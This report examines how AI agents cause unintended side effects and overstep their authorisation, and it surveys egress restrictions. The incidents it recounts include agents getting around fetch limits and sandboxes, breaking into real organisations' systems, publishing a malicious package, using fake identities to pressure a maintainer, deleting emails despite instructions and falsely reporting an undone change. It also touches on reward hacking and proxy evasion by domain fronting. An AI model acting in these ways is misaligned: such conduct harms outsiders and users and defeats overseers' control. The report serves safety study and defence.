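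In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had used URL shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. Claude was trying to read pages, and the short links were a by-product. Anthropic named one of the services, da.gd, whose operator had contacted the company (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Anthropic did not publish how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it had reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how many links Claude left behind.

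A short link takes up a few dozen bytes, so the burden on the service was probably tiny unless there were a great many. The contents of the long address could matter more. Addresses often include search terms, account numbers or access tokens, and Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that a website may keep any parameters in an address that Claude fetches. A shortener has to store the whole address to work, and anyone who obtains the short link can follow it. If the services in these cases accepted GET requests, a monitor that treated every GET as read-only would have recorded nothing unusual.

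When a browser opens a page with a GET request, scripts on the page can send further requests. Even Google's crawlers, which exist to read the web, send some PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests because of scripts on the pages they visit, according to http.dev. These three methods and two safe ones together make up under 1.5% of crawler requests. An agent with a browser can therefore send a state-changing request that it did not write and has no reason to know about.

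### POST requests that only read

Not every POST request changes something. Many websites send searches as POST requests, either because a complicated search doesn't fit into a web address or because the site's owner doesn't want search terms to appear in logs. A network proxy that allows GET requests and refuses POST requests will block these searches, while letting through some writes that are sent as GET requests.

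The method is even less useful with GraphQL, a language in which a program describes exactly the data it wants from an API. Reads and writes usually go to the same address as POST requests, and only the body differs. With an invented billing service, the two might look like this:

```graphql
query    { invoices(status: OVERDUE) { id customer } }
mutation { remindInvoice(id: 1042) { status } }
```

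Railway's API uses GraphQL, so the request that deleted PocketOS's volume had the same method and address as a request to list volumes would have. A filter that reads the request body can look for the word `mutation`, which marks an operation that changes something. That is another convention, though, because a programmer can also attach a side effect to a `query`.

Standards writers have tried to fix part of this with a new method, QUERY, for read requests that need a body. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, lists GET and QUERY as safe and POST as "potentially no". The HTTP Working Group, which develops the standard, says a client can repeat a QUERY without worrying about partial changes. http.dev now lists the method as RFC 10008. If services adopt it, a filter could let searches through without reading their contents. But QUERY is also only a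 definition of what a server should do, and the many existing services that use POST for searches have little reason to change.

### Commands, queries and saved functions

Agents send many of their requests through other software, which can hide the method altogether. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, has a general command for using the company's API:

```bash
gh api repos/acme/shop/issues                      # lists the issues
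gh api repos/acme/shop/issues -f title="refund"    # creates an issue
```

An agent might add `-f title="refund"` to a `gh api` command that lists a project's issues, in order to find the ones with that word in the title. But when a command includes such a field, `gh` switches from GET to POST unless the command specifies a method. The command therefore opens a new issue called "refund", even though it doesn't contain a word like "create" or "POST". People who follow the project may get an email about the new issue.

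In databases, the word SELECT is supposed to mark a query that only retrieves rows. But a query can call functions, and a function can do whatever its author programmed. If a company's developers had written a database function for sending reminders, this query would return 240 rows and contact 240 customers:

```sql
SELECT remind_customer(id) FROM invoices WHERE status = 'overdue';
```

Built-in functions can have effects too. In the PostgreSQL database, `nextval` uses up a number every time a query calls it, so an agent that calls it just to see the next number can leave a gap in a company's invoice numbers.

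Database permissions are a much better safeguard than inspecting the query's text. Willison describes a project in which PostgreSQL's privilege system enforces SELECT-only access, so the database rejects queries that would change a table. But developers can set a function to run with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's, and an account that may only select can then change rows by calling it.

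An agent's own saved functions can hide an effect several calls deep. If the agent writes a function called `weekly_report` that calls `list_overdue_invoices` from the first section, someone who reads all of `weekly_report` will see only a call that appears to list invoices.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves, including some that create tools during one task and reuse them in later ones. They saved each new tool behind a standard interface so the agent could call it again. With no attacker involved, agents built on leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. In a separate test, agents looked online for useful tools and found some that seemed appealing but contained malicious code. They failed to identify and reject these nearly 93%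 of the time.

The 76% figure covers security weaknesses in general, so it does not mean that three-quarters of saved functions have hidden side effects. In a more relevant illustration from the researchers, an agent reuses a tool outside the domain it was made for and exposes private information. For example, a function that uploads images to a public host is fine for a shop's product photographs, but it would publish a customer's passport if the agent later used it for proof of identity. A check when the agent first wrote the function would have found nothing wrong.

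The result for outside tools gives even less reason to expect that agents will notice hidden effects by reading the code. Those agents could inspect the tools but still accepted nearly all of the malicious ones. They were 2025 models, and current ones may do better. Flawed tools are also common. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 agent skills in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability.

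Qu and colleagues also compared six general defences for agents and found that none checks whether a tool's behaviour matches its description. One of the six, Progent, enforces the operator's rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A rule that permits `list_overdue_invoices` would also permit the reminders, because Progent controls the call and not the code behind it. Leaving that code unchecked is reasonable when a trusted company supplies the tools, but much less so when the agent wrote them itself.

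### Why no checker can be right about every program

A better checker would find more of these effects, but there is a proof that no checker can be right every time. Suppose somebody has written a function called `sends_email`. It examines any program and always returns the right answer, `True` if running the program would send an email and `False` if it would not. Then somebody else could write this:

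```python
def contrary():
    if not sends_email(contrary):          # what does the checker predict?
        send_email("test@example.com")     # then do the opposite
```

If the checker returns `False`, `contrary` sends an email, and if it returns `True`, `contrary` does nothing. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no checker can always be right.

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in 1953. Roughly, if a question about what programs do when they run has different answers for different programs, no program can answer it correctly for all of them. This includes whether a program deletes a file or spends money.

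A checker can still be useful despite the theorem. Nobody needs one that handles `contrary`, and most scripts that agents write are short and ordinary. The theorem also rules out only a checker that always gives a definite and correct answer. A checker can still sometimes return "don't know", or report a possible effect whenever it is unsure. A very crude version flags every program that uses the network. It would never miss a request, but it would also flag every harmless download.

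A more practical obstacle is that part of the code that determines a call's effect on an outside system runs on someone else's computer. Even a perfect analysis of the script can't show what happens after the request leaves the machine. It can show that the script sends a GET request to a certain address, but not that the server will delete a page in response.

### What checking can still do

Static analysis means examining code without running it. For the invoice function, an analyser would find the call to `remind` and could follow it into the billing library's source, where it would presumably reach a POST request. That is a useful warning that the method's name doesn't give. But Python code can choose a method while it runs, as in `getattr(client.invoices, action)(invoice.id)`, where `action` might be a word from a spreadsheet. Static analysis can't determine which method this will call,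 so an analyser designed to be cautious must flag the call.

Hou and colleagues' static analysis tool for finding runaway loops caught at most 91% of the faulty loops, which gives an idea of how accurate such analysis can be. Detecting side effects is a different problem, but it also depends on knowing how libraries behave, and an agent's script may use any of the hundreds of thousands of packages on PyPI.

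A command allowlist avoids the analysis by permitting only commands that someone has already judged harmless, such as `ls`, which lists files, or `git status`. Each entry has to specify the options as well as the command, because an entry for `gh api` alone would permit both listing issues and creating them. An entry for `python` would permit every script the agent could write.

Another approach is to have each tool's author declare what it does. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to outside services, has optional labels for this. Setting `readOnlyHint` to true means that the tool does not modify its environment. Other labels cover whether a tool's changes may be destructive and whether repeating a call has any further effect, which is the web's idea of idempotence. By default, client software should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes.

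MCP's specification requires client software to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the person who writes the tool also writes the label, and nothing checks that the label matches what the tool does. A malicious author can label a deletion as read-only, and an honest one can correctly label a lookup as read-only, later make it send a notification, and forget to change the label. The labels are most useful when the operator wrote the tools or has good reason to trust their maker.

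Labels also apply to individual tools, so a function that the agent writes has no label, even if it calls labelled tools. If the script pauses at each tool call, as in the design from the first section, the operator's software can check the label each time. An ordinary script that calls a service directly bypasses the labels.

Finally, a second language model can read the proposed call and judge whether it changes something. Some coding products include automatic reviewers like this. A model can use clues that a simple program can't, such as the ordinary meaning of the word "remind". But it makes mistakes and is inconsistent. The GPT-5.5 filter in Hou and colleagues' study had a miss rate of zero in one run and 12% in another.

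Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched past transcripts for security tests in which Claude had broken into real systems. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged (about 1.9%). The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

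These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many incidents there were. But they show that it was hard to tell from the records even whether a test could reach the internet. The results also depended on what the company was looking for. Rijo reports that it at first looked only for cases as serious as the break-ins. A reviewer model told to look for break-ins would not necessarily report a short link.

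### When it is worth asking a person

Since every method makes mistakes, the operator has to decide how much doubt justifies an interruption. Let *q* be the probability that a call has an unwanted effect, *L* the loss if it does and *k* the cost of asking a person. If the person would always catch the mistake, asking is worthwhile when

*qL* > *k*, or equivalently *q* > *k*/*L*.

Suppose asking an employee a question takes $1 of their time. If a call might email every customer, which would cost $5,000, the agent should ask when the probability of that is above 0.02%. If the worst a call might do is create a stray calendar entry, which would cost $2, the agent should ask only when the probability is above 50%. The same degree of doubt can therefore justify a question about one call but not the other, so a checker that reports only "probably read-only" gives the agent too little information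 to decide whether to ask.

People do not catch every mistake. If they catch half, asking prevents only half of the expected loss, and the condition becomes *qL*/2 > *k*. The loss is also hard to estimate, particularly when it falls on somebody else, and an operator that counts only its own losses will ask too rarely. For example, a false tip does very little harm to the company that runs the test but could greatly harm an innocent suspect.

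Small error rates add up over a long task. If a checker misses one state-changing call in a thousand, and an agent makes 200 such calls, the probability of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.18,

or about 18%. With a miss rate of 1% it is about 87%. A miss matters only if the call was also unwanted, so these are not the probabilities of an accident.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which they often aren't. A checker that mistakes `remind` for a lookup will probably make the same mistake on all 240 invoices. For a given average miss rate, clustered errors like these leave more tasks with no misses, but more misses in each task that has any.

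Setting the checker to flag more calls reduces misses but increases needless questions. Suppose a task has 4,000 calls, including the 200 that change state, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of the other 3,800. The operator then gets 190 questions about harmless calls, almost as many as about real changes. At $1 per question, this costs much less than asking about all 4,000 calls, but an operator who has just approved a long run of harmless calls may not read the next one carefully.

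### What a pure read can cost

A call that changes no records can still cause harm. Under the HTTP standard, reasonable use of a safe method is not expected to put an unusual burden on a server, but a loop that sends thousands of GETs a minute to a small website is not reasonable use. The owner pays for the traffic, and other visitors find the site slow or unavailable. Similarly, one badly written SELECT can occupy a database server for hours. PostgreSQL's `statement_timeout` setting, which Willison mentions alongside its privileges, cancels queries that run too long.

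Reads also count towards quotas. Services often limit how many requests each account can make in an hour. An agent that shares an account with the company's other software can use up the whole allowance through reads alone, causing the other programs to fail.

Some services charge for reading data. BigQuery, Google's database for very large datasets, can bill customers by the amount of data each query scans. An agent may add `LIMIT 10` to keep a query small, but BigQuery usually still scans the selected columns in full and charges for them, even though it returns at most ten rows.

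A program that only reads email can still change the mailbox. In IMAP, a protocol many programs use to read mail, the usual command for fetching a whole message also marks it as read. A variant called `BODY.PEEK` does not mark the message, but a script written from a common example may not use it. An agent that summarises an inbox overnight with the usual command will mark every message as read. If the summary leaves out a message from a client, a user who relies on unread marks to find new mail may never open it.

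## How often agents exceed what was asked, and why

In many of the accidents so far, the agent did not know what a call would do. But agents also exceed their instructions with calls they understand, for example by deleting emails when the user only wanted suggestions. Published rates of overstepping range from under 0.01% to 82%, mostly because researchers counted different things in very different situations.

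### What complaints can show

Al Hasan and Biswas gathered 16,586 GitHub issues (public reports that users file) about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. Three people then read these and confirmed 547.

The researchers rated 326 of the failures, about 60%, as high or critical. A critical failure does immediate and irreversible harm, and they gave that rating to the $2,400 Azure bill and the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code. People can recover from a failure rated high, but only with a lot of manual work.

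The failures included 134 destructive operations and 100 authorisation bypasses, in which an agent got around an access control, a list of forbidden actions or its sandbox. These counts overlap because one failure can have several labels. Over 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or setup and configuration. In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a settings file anyway, which stopped the service from starting, and then falsely reported that it had undone the change.

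Academic research has concentrated on other problems. Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 papers and found none that covered destructive operations. Six of the papers covered invented package names, which appeared in only one of the 547 failures. Invented names may still cause unreported harm, because a user may never find out that a malicious package has stolen a key.

Complaints cannot show how often agents fail. Dividing 547 by 16,586 gives 3.3%, but that is a share of issues, not of tasks. Let *N* be the number of tasks that agents carried out, *r* the share that ended in a safety failure, and *s* the share of those failures that somebody noticed and reported and that the researchers then confirmed. Then

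*N* × *r* × *s* = 547,

and only the total is known. If agents carried out 100 million tasks and one failure in 1,000 reached the study, *r* is about 0.5%. If one failure in ten did, *r* is about 0.005%.

The value of *s* also differs between kinds of failure. A developer notices a missing database at once but may never hear about an email the agent sent to a stranger, and the stranger has no reason to complain on a coding tool's GitHub page. The study therefore probably undercounts effects on third parties. It probably also overstates how severe a typical failure is, because few people report trivial ones.

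### Tasks built to tempt an agent

To measure how often agents overstep, researchers have to choose the tasks themselves and watch every run. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) began with 44 real cases in which an agent overstepped. They turned each into a task with an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of one or more actions that the instruction did not authorise. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to make another 242 tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there. An agent that posts a reply containing the user's private code and then reports the right fix has completed the task but overstepped.

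The sandbox does not block the unauthorised action, but the agent can always finish the task without it. The agent can also question a simulated user, who does not say where the boundary lies unless asked. The researchers ran each of the 286 tasks once with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether the agent had overstepped. A person labelled 100 of the runs without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 97.

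Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. Agents overstepped about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%). Overall, the rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

In 87 pairs of otherwise identical tasks, one version contained an attacker's planted instructions and the other contained an ordinary pressure. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) gives a vague scope and conflicting permissions as examples of such pressures. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with planted instructions and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure, so a perfect defence against attackers would leave most of this problem in place. In another 91 pairs, the unauthorised action was directly harmful in only one version.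 Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action was harmful and 20.8% when it was not. This difference is small enough to be chance, so the agents did not reliably hold back when an action would do harm.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference persisted when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, effort and type of work. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often in runs where they were already being careful. Even if asking caused the whole difference, making agents ask in every run would lower the overall rate only from 19.2% to about 14%.

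The 19.2% figure is more useful for comparing models and conditions than for predicting what will happen in an office. The researchers write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them, which is too strong because every task was modelled on a known failure and included some pressure to repeat it. An ordinary errand is probably safer. On the other hand, the judge looked only for the actions on each task's list, so an agent could do something else that nobody wanted and still pass. The tasks were also limited to five minutes, and a longer job gives an agent more chances to overstep. The figure also includes actions that change nothing outside the machine. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash was looking for a sales target in its workspace and read a private finance file elsewhere on the computer.

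### Figures from a developer

Developers publish their own rates in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed one test 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In a second test, run in Claude Code, the testers used prefills, meaning they supplied the beginning of the model's output and let it continue. Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18% to 25% of the time in that test, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

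Anthropic's automated monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which are single responses. That looks negligible beside the test results, but an agent may need hundreds of completions to finish a task. If it needs 500, a rate of 0.01% could mean a workaround in

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.05,

or about 5% of tasks. The share that the monitors detected is probably lower, since the measured rate was below 0.01% and one stubborn run can account for many of the workarounds. But monitoring also misses any workaround that it does not recognise. In a risk update in April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, and added that it could still take concerning actions to get around obstacles.

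### Instructions that drop out or lose their force

Some agents overstep because they have lost the instruction that would have stopped them. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and propose emails to delete or archive, but added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was working on.

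According to SmarterArticles, the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger. The likely explanation is compaction. When a conversation approaches the limit of the model's context window, the agent's software replaces older messages with a summary, and an instruction survives only if the summary includes it. A small test inbox may never trigger compaction, so the tests would not have revealed the problem.

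Yue later asked the agent if it remembered her rule about waiting for approval, and it answered that it did and had broken it. Taken literally, this contradicts the explanation that the agent had lost the rule, but her question restated the rule, so the agent could have agreed without having any record of it.

The inbox is only one case, and nobody has published the summary that the software produced. Al Hasan and Biswas provide broader evidence. They labelled 89 of the 547 failures they studied "contextual forgetting", in which the agent lost track of the state of the work or overrode instructions from earlier in the session.

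An instruction can also become less effective as the model keeps working, even though the model can still read it. Anthropic tested this when it investigated the security exercises in which Claude had broken into real systems. The researchers took the record of one run by Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, and replayed it from points just before harmful actions. They inserted a message telling the model not to interact with any system that the task did not name. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the message came last in the record, in 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did.

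Three turns are very few for an agent that may take a thousand, so a rule given at the start of a long task could be much weaker than its author expects. However, the replays start in the middle of an attack, when the model has already committed to it, so a rule that the agent reads before doing anything may be more effective.

### Working around a block

Other agents get around restrictions they run into. Anthropic blames this persistence for most of the incidents in its October 2026 report. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, points out that the incidents arose in harmless work such as web searches, scientific analysis and form filling. According to the summary, Anthropic thinks clearer statements of the target, permitted actions and network boundary might have prevented some of them. The company also acknowledges that real users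 give ambiguous tasks every day.

Experiments support persistence as a cause. Anthropic gave its models simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and system administration that they could not complete without probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, tried in 15% and 0% of runs. Persistence is therefore common but not inevitable, and it does not simply increase with a model's abilities.

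How far an agent persists also depends on whether it has a way to give up. In one of the security exercises, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to abort eight times during the run, but the command did not work because of a fault in Anthropic's software. Between these attempts, it broke into an outsider's machine. In another exercise, a research model went looking for new targets after its own had shut down. When Anthropic replayed this run and told the model it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time. Similarly, in Matter's experiment with unobtainable packages, the agent that had a clear way to report the problem never faked the package.

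Training seems to be part of the cause. Anthropic suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well by exploiting flaws in its training tasks instead of doing what their designers wanted. The company had built some deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. Anthropic released the version trained without them because employees found it much more usable and it did only slightly worse in safety tests, within the normal variation between training runs. The company now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

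The released version's training also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. Because this was not the only difference between the two versions, comparing them cannot show how much the penalty mattered. The penalty is still worrying, because Zhang and colleagues found that agents that asked questions overstepped less. Users like agents that finish without bothering them, but training for this preference may also teach an agent not to check what it is authorised to do.

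### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In four of Anthropic's security exercises, models broke into the systems of real organisations. Each was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system to find hidden data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration had left it on, and their instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and downloaded and changed user records. A research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 entered outsiders' systems after losing their targets. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. PyPI removed it within the hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, and the model used a leaked credential from one of them to enter a security company's database.

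Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a very similar case at OpenAI. OpenAI's models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company, so the behaviour is not limited to Claude. The same outside company, Irregular, was involved in both developers' tests, so the cases may also share weaknesses in how the exercises were designed.

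Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company had found a fourth incident, attributed the incidents mostly to the models' mistaken belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic thought the models had good reason to believe this, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September, after a closer investigation, the company withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

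If a mistaken belief caused the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. The researchers tested this by replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence. For Mythos 5, they replayed the moment when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. For Opus 4.7, they counted any contact with the real company's system.

| Model | What the researchers added | Replays in which it still went ahead |
|---|---|---|
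| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Clearer signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the live internet | None by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a years-old business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
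| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | None |

With the clearer signs, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often. Only the plain statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays. A simple mistake would not produce this pattern. The model apparently needed very little evidence to carry on and would stop only if it was certain that the system was real.

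Mythos 5 could also read the evidence correctly when it wasn't already committed to a plan. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the original run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had drawn that conclusion from about 1%. The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers soon after it committed to the plan, but in only about 15% some 180 actions later.

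Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no sign that the model knew it was misleading anyone. On this account, the model believed it was in a simulation partly because it was persisting in a course it had already chosen and interpreted the evidence to fit. The method is limited because the replays started from a record that included the model's earlier misconduct, and because changing what a model writes about its surroundings may not change what it believes.

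Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. Proof that the business existed made no difference, so only a notice about permission helped. When Anthropic first asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of cases, but when asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that it was not authorised. An agent in an office could easily make the same mistake by treating access to a system as permission to use it.

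The habit of assuming a simulation may also come from training, much of which takes place in simulated environments, where the assumption is usually correct. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 used this assumption to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour in about 0.025% of its training episodes. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's payment card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was in a sandbox, and nobody lost any money, but a real expenses system could look much the same to the model.

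### Reruns on newer models

Anthropic then tested whether its newer models would do the same, using a simulated version of the exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

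Anthropic had not warned of this in Mythos 5's system card, where it rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 39% in the rerun. The pre-release tests did not include a security exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution. A good result on a system card is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations the tests leave out.

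The newer models did better, but the reason is unclear. They took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found that they reached this conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to cause harm when they did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the lower rates may not hold outside a test.

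### The UK tests

AISI had its own incident in July 2026. The institute had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and the tenth was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

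In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases a careful person, rather than a technical barrier, had prevented it.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The true uncertainty is greater because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

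Several features of the test encouraged the behaviour. The agents were not explicitly told to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. That belief can't be the full explanation, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers. This is further evidence that mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the behaviour.

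### What carries over to ordinary work

The 21% and 82% figures do not measure how likely an agent is to misbehave during routine work such as sorting invoices. Security exercises instruct the model to break into something, so attacking the wrong system is only slightly different from the assigned task. An agent sorting invoices would have to depart much further from its instructions to attack a system. The testers had also removed safeguards that ordinary customers have, and the runs behind Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In the reruns, a second model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious as the four, which suggests that break-ins are rare even in testing.

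The evidence on milder behaviour applies better to ordinary use. Anthropic's sandbox tests used ordinary coding jobs, and its October cases arose in everyday tasks, although the company considers those cases significantly less severe than the break-ins. AISI (2026) also argues in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that such failures matter beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

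To estimate a rate for ordinary work, an operator needs two numbers. Let *B* stand for the event that a task contains a block the agent cannot legitimately get past, and *O* for the event that the agent oversteps. The share of tasks in which a block leads to overstepping is

Pr[*B*] × Pr[*O* | *B*].

The sandbox tests estimate only how often an agent tries to get around a block once it meets one. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions in its tests arise in real use. If 1% of an operator's tasks contained such a block and its agent tried to get around 15% of them, as Opus 5 did, the agent would overstep in 0.15% of tasks. For a company that runs 2,000 tasks a day, that would be three a day.

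## Restricting which outside systems the code can reach

An agent that oversteps in a few tasks a day needs a safeguard that does not depend on its own judgement. An egress restriction limits which outside addresses sandboxed code can reach. It blocks a request to an unlisted address whether the agent misread a method name, lost an instruction or was working around an obstacle. Companies introduced these restrictions mainly to keep attackers from stealing code and passwords through an agent, but they also prevent many accidents.

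### The way out of the sandbox

A program can normally connect to any address on the internet. An egress restriction blocks direct connections, so the program can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards or rejects each request. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code uses the operating system to enforce this. On Linux, each command runs in a private network with no link to the real one, and on a Mac the system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. Claude Code then sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which tools like `curl`, `npm` and `git` read to find the proxy.

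The proxy's decision can be as short as this:

```python
def decide(host, method):                  # runs outside the sandbox
    if host in denied:
        return "refuse"
    if host not in allowed:
        return ask_user(host)              # or refuse, if nobody is there
    if method not in permitted_methods:    # only some proxies check this
        return "refuse"
    return "forward"
```

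Claude Code starts with an empty allowlist and normally prompts the user the first time a command needs a new host. "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" allows it in later sessions too. Either answer covers everything the code then sends to that host, so a user who approves a lookup has also allowed any later deletion there.

Programs that ignore the proxy variables, as most database drivers do, have no direct route out of the sandbox, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. An agent like the one in the Prisma accident could not have emptied a remote database from inside this sandbox, but it also could not have done any useful work on the database.

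### What encryption hides

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. For example, to reach a billing service through a proxy, a program first sends a short request that the proxy can read, `CONNECT api.billing.example:443`. The proxy checks the hostname, opens a connection and then passes encrypted data in both directions. It can see the host, port, time and amount of data, but not the HTTP method, the rest of the address, the credential or the contents, so it can't distinguish a request for the overdue invoices from a request to send a reminder.

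To enforce a rule that permits only GET, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. It presents its own certificate in place of the billing service's, and the operator has to configure the programs in the sandbox to trust that certificate. The proxy decrypts each request, checks the method and encrypts the request again for the real service. This gives the proxy access to every password and customer record that passes through. Programs that accept only certificates on their own list will fail to connect.

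Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting decrypts traffic to insert credentials but does not filter the contents, so an operator who wants to limit HTTP methods has to supply another proxy. OpenAI's Codex has a "limited" mode for its local proxy that permits the safe methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), this mode disables SOCKS5, a more general proxy protocol, because the proxy can't inspect an encrypted SOCKS5 connection to check that it only reads data.

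The host name isn't fully reliable either, because the program supplies it. On some large hosting networks that serve many sites, a program can use domain fronting, which means asking the proxy for an allowed site and then naming a different one inside the encrypted request. This takes deliberate effort, so it matters more for attacks, or for an agent trying to get around a block, than for accidents such as a misread method name.

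### What the products allow by default

The defaults of widely used coding agents range from no network at all to the whole internet.

| Product | What the agent's commands can reach by default | Optional limit on methods | Who can widen access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Everything, because the sandbox is off; once it is on, only hosts that someone approves | No | The user, unless an administrator locks the list |
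| Claude Code in the cloud | Package registries and other listed sites | No | The user, or an organisation's owner for a shared environment |
| Codex on the user's machine | Nothing | Yes | The user |
| Codex in the cloud | Nothing after setup | Yes | Whoever manages the environment |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | GitHub, package registries and similar download sites | No | Repository administrators, unless the organisation forbids it |
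| Cursor's cloud agents | Everything | No | Each user, unless an administrator on the Enterprise plan locks the setting |

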